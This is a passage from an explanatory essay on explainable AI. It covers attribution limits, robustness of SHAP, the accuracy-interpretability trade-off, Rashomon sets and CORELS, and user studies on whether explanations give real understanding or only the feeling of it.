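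Failing a sanity check is not conclusive either. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the outcome depends on the images. When a photograph contains little besides a bird, maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight the bird. The researchers therefore made images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so they knew which object should matter to each network. Guided Backpropagation passed the check on these images.

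### What an attribution cannot reveal

Ana wants to know what would happen if something about her changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for many models, a large family of attribution methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

The family consists of methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output for some baseline, such as the training data or a blank image. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would have had alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which is why many people consider them more reliable.

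Suppose a model scores applicants by income alone. The baseline is someone who earns £20,000 and scores 0.2, and the applicant earns £50,000 and scores 0.6. Since there is only one feature, completeness fixes its attribution at 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Two different models could produce these scores. In the steady model, the score rises evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 and keeps rising above £50,000. In the peaked model, it climbs to 0.8 at £40,000, falls to 0.6 at £50,000 and keeps falling. A pay rise would raise the applicant's score under the steady model and lower it under the peaked one, but income's attribution is 0.4 in both.

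Someone who sees only the 0.4 has to guess whether a rise would help. If she answers "yes" with probability *p*, she is right with probability *p* about the steady model and 1 − *p* about the peaked one. These probabilities always add up to 1, so across the two models she does no better than a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any score, and any two ways a model might respond to changes in a feature near the applicant's own value, there is a model of each kind for which the feature gets exactly that score.

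The proof assumes that inputs vary continuously, or at least take many values, and that the baseline includes cases outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces joined together. Ordinary neural networks are such a class. The theorem doesn't cover the toy model because its inputs are only yes or no.

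The theorem does not rule out reliable attributions when its assumptions don't hold. An attribution can be perfectly reliable for someone who already knows that the model is linear, and the gradient correctly shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable for real networks than for the peaked model. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and recorded the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting whether increasing a feature would help and at identifying features that barely mattered. The gradient and LIME could do better on simpler tables of data. No method did better on images, although each feature there was a single pixel, which few users would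 ask about.

SHAP correctly calculates how Shapley's rule divides the difference from the baseline, but it is a mistake to read the result as a forecast. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' measured survival. That does not follow, because a model can give the same output at a feature's baseline and current values even if its output changes steeply in between. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which for the applicant on £50,000 means entering £51,000.

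### Robust against what?

Researchers also judge an explanation by its robustness, meaning whether it stays the same when something else changes. Whether a change in the explanation is a fault depends on what else changed.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that runs SHAP twice on the same model and applicant and gets two different lists of important features. SHAP often estimates its values from a random sample of feature combinations, because a large model has too many to try. Since the model and applicant are the same, the difference is an error, and a larger sample should shrink it. But Martens and colleagues also note that one output can have several satisfactory explanations. Ben's income and clean record are enough for approval, and so are his income and guarantor. If a method sometimes reports the first pair and sometimes the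 second, neither report is false.

Retraining is different because it produces a new model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers inputs that carry much the same information, such as an applicant's income and her debt-to-income ratio. One training run may produce a model that relies on income, and another run on the same data with a different random seed may produce one that relies on the ratio. No single ranking of the two inputs can match both models. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it may matter often. The paper, a preprint by independent researchers, reports that rankings changed with retraining in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

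Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the data cannot separate two features. The average is a good guide to what the data support, but it may misdescribe the one model that refused the applicant. If an explanation changes after retraining, each version may still have been faithful to its own model.

### Claims that the model can refute

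Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to run the model has since become part of a system for writing explanations. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, start from systems in which a language model chooses explanation methods, runs them and reports the results in ordinary prose. Such a system can turn a doubtful SHAP score into a confident paragraph. Their method, FAX, treats the paragraph as a draft and tests it:

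1. The language model breaks the draft into separate claims about the black box.
2. It notes where each claim came from, and marks it for testing if the source was an unreliable method or the language model's own general knowledge.
3. For each marked claim, it plans up to three tests whose results the claim predicts. A test either edits the input and runs the black box again, or searches for an edit that changes the decision.
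4. It labels the claim corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
5. It rewrites the explanation, keeping the corroborated claims, removing or correcting the refuted ones, and leaving out the inconclusive ones or marking them as uncertain.

Kim and colleagues tried this on programs that play Crafter, a game in which a character gathers materials and makes tools. Suppose that, according to the draft, a program made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can delete the iron from the scene and test whether the program still makes the pickaxe.

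They trained three such programs, rewarding one for finding diamonds and another for hoarding items, and penalising the third for attacking monsters. They therefore knew something about what each program had learned to pursue, much as the makers of the two-object images knew which object mattered. They did not know the programs' full workings, since a reward does not determine how a program reaches its decisions. But because the rewards differed, general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain a particular program.

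To score an explanation, the researchers gave it to the same language model that FAX runs on, which wrote five predictions of what the program would do in edited scenes. They then ran the program to check the predictions. Over 41 scenarios, FAX averaged 0.46 for faithfulness. The best alternative, which displayed the raw results of several explanation methods, averaged 0.20. FAX without its testing stage scored 0.17, and a version that reflected on its draft without testing it scored 0.18, so the improvement came from the tests rather than the rewriting. A language model with no explanation tools scored 0.14 for faithfulness but 0.99 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance.

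The improvement is large, but more than half the predictions drawn from FAX's explanations were still wrong. The score also depends on which claims an explanation makes, since simple claims lead to easier predictions. No people took part, so we don't know whether human readers would predict better too. The testing more than doubled the amount of text the system had to process.

On three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, FAX lost its advantage, scoring 0.70 against 0.74 for the language model without tools. Guessing would score 0.5. Kim and colleagues think the language model had already learned whether factors such as high glucose usually raise or lower such predictions. To check, they retrained each classifier without its most important input, so any explanation that still relied on that input had to be wrong. Good predictions are therefore evidence that an explanation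 is faithful only if a well-informed reader could not have made them without it.

Claims also need careful wording to be tested this way. If the bank claims that Ben's clean record was essential, a test will refute the claim, because the model still approves him without that record. The claim that his income and clean record were together enough for approval passes, as it did under Sullivan's elimination rule. "Approved partly because of his clean record" is too vague for either test.

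Running a model can test only claims about how its outputs depend on its inputs. It can't show whether the toy model checks income first or last, because the outputs are the same either way. To find that out, someone has to look inside the model. Claims about a network's internal parts and a language model's account of its own reasoning need separate tests. Ana doesn't need those tests if she only wants to know whether a guarantor would have got her the loan.

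## Does making a model interpretable cost accuracy?

If the bank decided loans with the toy model, Ana would not need anyone to test an explanation for her, because she could read the rule herself. The usual argument for a black box is that a model simple enough to read would make more mistakes. This supposed conflict is known as the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but people use the phrase for three different claims:

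- The most accurate model available for a task is often a black box.
- No interpretable model could be as accurate.
- Explaining a model after it is built makes it less accurate.

There is a trade-off in principle only if no interpretable model could match the black box's accuracy. A black box may be the most accurate model available only because nobody has tried hard to build an interpretable one. Post hoc explanation can't reduce a model's accuracy, because it doesn't change the outputs. In *HIVE* (2021), a procedure for testing visual explanations on people, participants state how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. Any loss of accuracy in that choice comes from using a different model.

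### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim is mainly about tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age, income or number of past arrests. She argues that on such data, neural networks and large combinations of decision trees are often no more accurate than short rule lists. She also points out that a chart of the trade-off in DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI programme plots no data and has no units on its axes.

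Her best-known example is COMPAS, a secret tool that uses more than 130 factors to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The CORELS algorithm produced a much simpler model from records in Broward County, Florida. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. COMPAS and the simpler model have similar rates of each kind of error.

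This is a good reason for courts not to pay for COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about complex models. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if its owner published it. So the comparison is between a simple model and a secret one. She also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine learning methods predicted re-arrest about as accurately as interpretable ones.

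A 2018 competition provides a better test. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default on credit, then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes on the data. She and her collaborators won a prize with an additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input.

Interpretability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on any fixed set of data. But her team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the records and false assumptions about them, and correcting these led to much better predictions. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset would not show this benefit.

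### Why many good models make a simple one likely

Rudin's explanation for these results is the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as every model *f* in a given collection for which

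*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best) + θ,

where *L* is a model's error on the training data and θ is the margin that counts as close.

Suppose the bank has records of 800 borrowers, 100 for each combination of the toy model's inputs.

| Income | Past default | Guarantor | Repaid, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | Yes | 90 |
| High | No | No | 80 |
| High | Yes | Yes | 60 |
| High | Yes | No | 48 |
| Low | No | Yes | 52 |
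| Low | No | No | 45 |
| Low | Yes | Yes | 30 |
| Low | Yes | No | 10 |

A model must approve or refuse each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models. The most accurate one approves the four combinations in which most people repaid. It is wrong about the 251 borrowers who did not do what most others with their combination did. Changing its answer for high earners with a default and no guarantor adds only four errors, because they split 48 to 52. The same is true of low earners with a clean record and a guarantor. Changing its answer for any other combination adds at least ten. If θ is one percentage point, or eight errors, the Rashomon set contains four models.

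| Approve anyone with | Errors out of 800 |
|---|---|
| At least two of the three advantages | 251 |
| High income, and a clean record or a guarantor (the toy model) | 255 |
| High income, or both a clean record and a guarantor | 255 |
| High income | 259 |

So the bank could ignore two of its three inputs and lose one percentage point of accuracy. But the choice of model matters to Ana, because two of these models would approve her and two would refuse her.

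The income rule does well here only because repayment is hard to predict. Suppose 95 out of 100 people in each combination had done what the majority did. Changing the most accurate model's answer for any combination would then add 90 errors, so that model would be the only member of the set. It would make 40 errors, and the income rule would make 220.

Rudin's central argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) is that when the inputs leave the outcome uncertain, as with loans, crime and much of medicine, many models are almost equally accurate, and some of them are likely to be simple. She doesn't expect the same when the input determines the answer. For example, a photograph determines whether there is a chair in it, so models can keep improving at detecting chairs until they are almost never wrong.

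Semenova and colleagues calculate how many simple models are needed to be fairly sure that at least one is good. Suppose there are 100,000 models, 1 per cent of them are in the Rashomon set, and the simple ones are a random sample. The chance that 526 simple models all fall outside the set is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half of one per cent. Allowing for unrepresentative training data, they can guarantee with 99 per cent probability that the best simple model is close to the best model overall. If only 0.1 per cent of the models are good, the guarantee requires 5,156 simple ones.

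Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not really a random sample. Their more realistic condition is that every complex model has a simple one that behaves much like it. That is plausible for a model that uses age and past arrests, but not for a network that recognises birds, because no short rule about individual pixels would behave like the network. Nobody can check in advance that a simple model will do well on future cases, but Semenova and colleagues suggest an easy way to get a clue, by running several standard algorithms on the data. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and an interpretable model is worth looking for.

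### Finding the simple model

A simple and accurate model can exist without anyone having found it. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimizes

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

The developer chooses λ, which is how much extra error she would accept to have one fewer rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it corrects at least 1 per cent of the cases. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

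Older programs built decision trees one split at a time. Rudin says the resulting trees could have 200 conditions where five would have been as accurate. She thinks this misled Breiman, who gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. He was grading CART, the tree-building program he had helped create in 1984, which may have missed better trees.

Interpretable models can still be harder to build. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) report that methods that explicitly look for small models take significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". Rudin points out that developers also need expert knowledge of the subject to decide what would make a model readable. A company could therefore choose a black box because it is cheaper to build, even if it is no more accurate.

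### What comparisons on tables of data have found

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection of datasets. The difference may still matter. Suppose a complex model raises a bank's share of correct decisions from the 70 per cent it could get by guessing to 90 per cent. A simple model with nine-tenths of that improvement would reach 88 per cent and make 20 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants than the complex one.

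*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) also reports that opaque combinations of models are more accurate than interpretable ones, but that the difference is limited. In an experiment in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020), about 80 per cent of participants were willing to use a readable rule if it lost no more than 4 per cent of the black box's accuracy.

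The size of the gap also depends on which interpretable model is used in the comparison. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, such as a price, explainable boosting machines (a type of additive model) and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula that fits the data) usually did best. When the task was to choose between two categories, no method was consistently ahead. The study included no black boxes, so it does not measure the trade-off itself, but it does show that a gap between a neural network and a single interpretable method may reflect the weakness of that method. Billa and colleagues cite a study by Kruschel and others, mainly of additive models, as strong evidence against the trade-off.

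According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models are competitive with neural networks on tables of data, especially small ones, but lose accuracy where the outcome depends mostly on combinations of inputs. For example, suppose a fraud detector should flag a payment when exactly one of the card and the buyer is foreign. An additive model gives *c* points for a foreign card, *b* points for a foreign buyer and none for domestic ones, and flags any total above a threshold *t*. To flag both kinds of mismatch, *c* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. To avoid flagging a payment where both are domestic, *t* must be at least 0. It follows that *c* + *b* > *t*, so the model wrongly flags a foreign buyer with a foreign card.

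No choice of points avoids this, yet "flag the payment if the card and the buyer don't match" is a readable rule. Showing that one kind of interpretable model fails on a task doesn't prove that interpretability lowers accuracy on that task.

### Are the interpretable models easier to understand?

All these comparisons assume that trees and additive models are easier to understand than black boxes. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It’s Just Not That Simple*, tested this on people. They used two interpretable and two black-box types of model to identify Portuguese students at risk of failing and to estimate house prices in King County, Washington. Participants tried to predict a model's output for a particular student or house and to pick the feature that mattered most. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confused they were.

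Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the interpretable models and the black boxes. People using black boxes got the best results on both objective tasks. One reason was that people misread the interpretable models. When shown a decision tree diagram, they often chose the feature at the top as the most important, whether or not it was. Extra information also confused some people.

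The result is a reason not to call a model interpretable just because of its type. But predicting an output requires only what Páez calls functional understanding. A participant might predict that a student with many past failures is at risk without having learned anything about the model. Bell and colleagues themselves say that users can understand what a black box does without understanding how it works. An auditor looking for something like the asthma rule needs to know how the model works.

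On general measures of accuracy, the two kinds of model performed about equally well. The black boxes did better only on a measure specific to the task, such as the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases that a model ranks highest. This exception could matter to a school with enough tutors for a quarter of its students, because a model's overall accuracy may not help the school decide which students to tutor.

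### Images and text

The accuracy gap is harder to close when the inputs are pixels or words. Rudin wrote in 2025 that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. A short rule list works on columns such as "age" and "past default", but a single pixel has no such meaning, so a model first has to turn the pixels into more useful features.

One response is to make part of the network readable. Rudin describes a prototype network for identifying birds. During training, it selects parts of the photographs as typical examples, or prototypes, such as the head of a particular species. To classify a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the picture resemble these prototypes, then adds up the weighted similarities for each species. A user can see which parts it matched with which prototypes, and these matches determine the answer. Rudin reports that such networks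 are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were made from. Grote and Buchholz report in *Shaking up the dogma* that a later version for breast lesions on mammograms comes close to the best available accuracy.

They point out that this success depends on a change in what "interpretable" means. The network is still deep, and nobody can follow the calculation that decides how similar two patches are. If it matches a sparrow's throat to a prototype, a user can't tell whether colour, texture or lighting was responsible. Prototype networks have nearly closed the accuracy gap for people who want to know which parts of a picture matter and what the network compares them with, but not for people who want to follow the whole calculation.

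Medical images are a difficult case for Rudin's distinction between noisy and noise-free problems. Even a perfect X-ray leaves it uncertain whether a patient will die of pneumonia, so many models may be about equally accurate, as they are with loans. But the input is still pixels, and having many equally accurate models (a large Rashomon set) is little use if none of them is simple.

For text, nobody can say how much accuracy an interpretable alternative to a large language model would lose, because there is no settled measure of accuracy. Grote and Buchholz leave these models out of their analysis because developers train them on so much of the internet that it is unclear whether a correct answer reflects ability or memorization.

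### Is there a trade-off in principle?

Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict. They contrast this with fairness, where mathematicians have proved that some standards are incompatible. They think a similar proof would be difficult for interpretability because what counts as interpretable depends on the context, whereas accuracy has a precise definition.

One can prove a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy after fixing a definition of simplicity. In one such framework, Agarwal proves that for every simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both more accurate and fairer. But the improvement could be tiny, and the more complex model could still be readable. For example, among the 256 loan models, the bank can improve on the income rule by also considering defaults and guarantors, and the result still fits in one sentence. The trade-off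 extends to interpretability only when the better model is too complicated for the people who need to understand it.

Grote and Buchholz say that accuracy and interpretability truly trade off only if we can't have both in full and the choice between them is hard. A choice is hard when each option is better in some respects and neither is clearly better overall. They argue that often one of these conditions isn't met. Models for tabular data, and perhaps prototype networks, can be interpretable without losing accuracy. In other cases, one value clearly matters more. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists treat its predictions as hypotheses to test by experiment, so for now they should choose the most accurate model, even if nobody can understand how it works.

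The choice is easy in the AlphaFold example, but a biologist who also wants to know why proteins fold as they do still lacks an answer. Grote and Buchholz suggest that researchers might later train a simpler model to imitate the opaque one with little loss of accuracy, but they acknowledge nobody has tried this on AlphaFold.

The philosophers Crook and Kästner argue that there is no trade-off between prediction and understanding in neuroscience, where researchers use neural networks to study the brain. Their claim is about using a model to understand the brain, not about understanding the model itself, so it could be true even if the networks that best predict brain activity are always hard to interpret.

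### The trade-off inside an explanation

People who keep the black box and explain it with a surrogate face a different trade-off. A shorter surrogate is easier to understand but usually leaves out more of what the black box does. For example, the bank might hide the toy model and explain it with a rule that uses as few inputs as possible.

| Inputs mentioned | A best rule of that length | Combinations matched, out of 8 |
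|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuse everyone | 5 |
| 1 | Approve if income is high | 7 |
| 2 | Approve if income is high and the record is clean | 7 |
| 3 | The toy model's own rule | 8 |

The bank can choose a length with the formula that CORELS uses, if it counts disagreements with the black box as errors and inputs as rules. With λ at 0.1, the one-input rule scores 1/8 + 0.1 = 0.225 and the full rule scores 0 + 0.3 = 0.3, so the bank would send the one-input rule. With λ at 0.05, the one-input rule scores 0.175 and the full rule scores 0.15, so it would send the full rule. The length of the explanation therefore depends on how much error the bank will accept for a shorter rule, even when the black box stays the same.

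The bank would make different decisions if it replaced its model with the income rule, but using the rule only to explain the model leaves its decisions unchanged and misinforms some of the people who ask about them. In this example, the people misinformed are all in Ana's position, with a high income, a default and no guarantor. An average fidelity of seven out of eight would not reveal that. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study the fairness of explanations in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* and recommend telling users about such gaps in fidelity.

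An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem if it is short enough to serve as its own explanation. A longer one may need a summary, which can be wrong. But Rudin notes that even a large logical model can have a short explanation for each decision. A decision tree with 1,024 endpoints is too big for anyone to take in, but if every path through it has ten yes-or-no questions, an applicant's ten answers explain exactly why she was refused.

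## Do explanations give people understanding or only the feeling of it?

An applicant who reads the ten answers that led to her rejection may feel that she understands the decision. Many studies of AI explanations have done little more than ask people whether they feel they understand, but people are poor judges of how well they understand things.

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things such as tides and rainbows, then to explain how these worked. After trying, people lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It is stronger for knowledge of how something works than for facts or procedures. Someone who can name the parts of a bicycle may wrongly think she knows how they work together, though she would notice at once if she had forgotten the capital of a country.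 People may also resist correction. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review for DARPA's explainable AI programme, describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect an oversimplified understanding.

Better experiments therefore make people use what they have learned. Participants may have to predict a model's output for a new case or notice when its output is wrong. Researchers can also ask them to rate their understanding before and after the test, to see whether it lowers their confidence.

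### Confidence before and after a test

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for an illusion of understanding in people using SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. A black-box model of 100 decision trees estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven facts, such as credit history and number of dependents. The screen showed 16 loan requests at a time and shaded each fact red if it raised the estimate or blue if it lowered it. Participants could call up more requests, or invent one and see what the model predicted.

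Forty people took part with a moderator, and 107 took part alone online. They explored the explanations, wrote down how they thought the model worked, took a test and saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant knowing which features mattered more than others, and 7 meant also knowing the effects of particular values and how they interact.

| Average rating after | With a moderator | Online |
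|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's confidence, but the test results then lowered it below its level before the explanations. Writing down how the model worked lowered the ratings of 19 of the 40 people with a moderator, but only 27 of the 107 online, who spent much less time on it.

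The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose which of five ranges the model's estimate would fall into, and in two, they chose which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest estimate. Someone guessing would get about 1.9 right (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so they had learned something about the model, but not much.

But the test was stricter than the ratings. People who gave a rating of 4 claimed only to know which features matter most, and someone can know that and still put an estimate of 68 per cent in the wrong range. The average answer was only about one range away from the correct one. The study shows that people expected to do better than they did, but it can't show how much the explanations helped, because everyone had seen them before taking the test.

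Six participants thought aloud, which revealed some of their mistakes. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another feature also contributed. Chromik and colleagues suspect that Shapley values encourage such mistakes, because a single score per feature hides how the features work together. For example, in the toy loan model, Ben's high income has a Shapley value of 2/3, which is correct but explains only the decision about him. Someone who applied that score to Ana, whose high income is her only advantage, might wrongly expect the model to approve her.

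### The score depends on the questions

A person's test score, like a surrogate's fidelity, depends on which cases the test includes. Someone who believes that the toy model approves everyone with a high income would get full marks on a test without Ana's case and zero on a test of her case alone. A high score is therefore evidence of understanding only for the kind of question on the test.

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results showing the same problem with real participants. Shapley explanations improved people's understanding of a decision but did not significantly help them work out how to change it, although people thought they could do this. Counterfactual explanations did help with that, but they did not significantly improve understanding, and they made people worse at generalizing to other cases, perhaps by drawing attention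 to only a few features. Explanations that revealed the mechanism itself did well on all three measures. A refused applicant may need only to know what to change, while an auditor has to generalize, so an explanation that passes a test for one may not help the other.

### Seeing the rule but missing the mistake

If post hoc explanations leave people overconfident, a natural remedy is to show them the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

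The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a linear model that used either two features or eight, and they saw either its weights and predictions or only its predictions. All four saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, so any difference between them came from how the researchers presented the model. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

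People who could see the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although they would have made better estimates by copying the model.

The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen because the model would overprice it. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 above an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who saw the model as a black box. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

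Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they missed how unusual the apartment was. Predicting the model's output first may also have drawn people's own estimates towards it, since those who could see the weights predicted the inflated price more accurately. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it returned among people who received no warning, but essentially disappeared among those warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

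Readable models may still help people find errors, despite these results. The researchers designed the trap by reading the weights and seeing that the model overvalued bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. They were looking for a case where the model would fail, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another. Caruana and colleagues were in a similar position to the researchers when they found the asthma pattern, but a doctor using the same model on a busy ward would be more like the participants. The experiments tested only lay people and one simple kind of model, so they can't show how well the doctor would do.

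### Do people make better decisions?

Measuring people's decisions avoids the problem of choosing questions about the model, but it requires comparing people who receive predictions and explanations with people who receive only predictions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that AI predictions generally made people more accurate, but the evidence that explanations helped further was inconclusive. Without the predictions-only group, the researchers would have credited the explanations with the whole improvement.

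*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 27 articles about tasks in which people choose between fixed options. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given AI advice without explanations (7,706 participants). Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains. Performance did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and sets of similar examples.

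One reason for the small benefit may be that explanations make people agree with the AI whether it is right or wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes this result for explanations based on rules or examples. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a user rejects 10 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so she is correct on 70 + 10 = 80. With convincing explanations, she rejects only 4 of each and is correct on 76 + 4 = 80. She now trusts the system more and accepts 16 wrong answers instead of 10, but her accuracy is the same.

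Decisions are also an indirect measure of understanding. A doctor may understand exactly why a model flagged a scan and still not be able to tell whether the patient has a tumour.

### Persuaded without a reason

Explanations can raise trust even when they contain no reason for the advice. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) imagined a shopkeeper who pays to have a navigation program send drivers past the shop. They showed 50 people maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time. Participants chose a route, saw a program's recommendation and chose again. The recommended route was usually longer, and nothing in the explanation justified it.

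The researchers based the programs on findings about what people like in an explanation.

| Program | What it offered | How often people switched |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | A long, general text about distance, terrain and traffic signals | Over 43% |
| Contrastive | A comparison with only the longer, slower routes | Over 43% |
| Sociable | Flattery about the user's taste | 18% |
| Statistical | General formulas for travel time | 15% |
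| Plain | A table of routes ranked by speed, with no explicit explanation | 10.7% |

Forty-four of the 50 participants changed their minds at least once. The two most persuasive programs were also the most popular. When asked which program they would install in their car, 40 per cent of participants chose the exhaustive one and 38 per cent chose the contrastive one.

Masters and colleagues call the exhaustive program "entirely truthful". Its general statements about traffic were true but not faithful, because they had nothing to do with why it recommended the route. Checking them for factual errors would not have exposed the deception.

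The study was small, and participants lost nothing by taking a slower route on an imaginary journey. The plain program also ranked the routes by speed, which made its bad advice easier to spot, so the missing explanation may not be the only reason it persuaded fewer people. Because the researchers designed the programs to mislead, the results show that persuasive explanations can mislead people but don't measure how often ordinary ones do.

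### When a faithful explanation looks arbitrary

An explanation based on the model's own calculations can have the opposite problem and leave people unconvinced. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare two kinds of explanation for a verdict on whether a product review was fake. One traced a neural network's output back to the words in the review that contributed to it, and highlighted them. The other was a short text by ChatGPT. The researchers had interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, and told ChatGPT to explain its verdicts in those terms.

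Participants compared the two explanations for six reviews, on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better). Ratings averaged 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.04 for persuasiveness. Many participants found the highlighting confusing or arbitrary. This may be unavoidable for this task, because fake and genuine reviews use much the same words. A classifier can detect differences in how often the words occur, but a shopper who sees "great" or "daughter" highlighted still doesn't learn why the review is suspicious.

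The text gave reasons that shoppers recognise. One was that a reviewer had bought the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. That may be a good reason to doubt the review, but ChatGPT may not have relied on it. Naveed and colleagues say that their instructions were not meant to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. They did not measure how faithful either explanation was, and the two explained different classifiers, so the study does not compare a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one of the same decision.

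The ratings of understanding are also hard to interpret. They correlated at 0.99 with ratings of satisfaction, so they may show little more than which explanation people liked. One question behind the understandability score was whether the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. Participants could see that the text was clearer, but they couldn't tell whether it described what ChatGPT had done. ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so nobody had the chance to reject a convincing explanation of a wrong answer.

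Naveed and colleagues conclude that an explanation should make the system's decision checkable and connect it to evidence that people can assess. Highlighting at best does the first, and the text explanation does the second. Researchers could test whether the text explanation also does the first by deleting the mention of the Christmas present from the review and checking whether ChatGPT still calls the review fake.

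### Can better design help?

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these participants were lay people using unfamiliar displays for a few minutes. Explanations might work better for people who know the subject. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), experts did real tasks from their own work with help from either a black-box AI or the same kind of AI with heat maps. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with the heat maps. The experts probably did better because they could check the marked area against what they knew, which would make the heat map useful even if it didn't explain how the AI reached its answer.

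Explanations may also help experts judge their own limits. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which experts could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own ability more accurately, and so delegated more often and more effectively. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites evidence that AI novices gain less from explanations than experts do and are more likely to feel satisfied without good reason.

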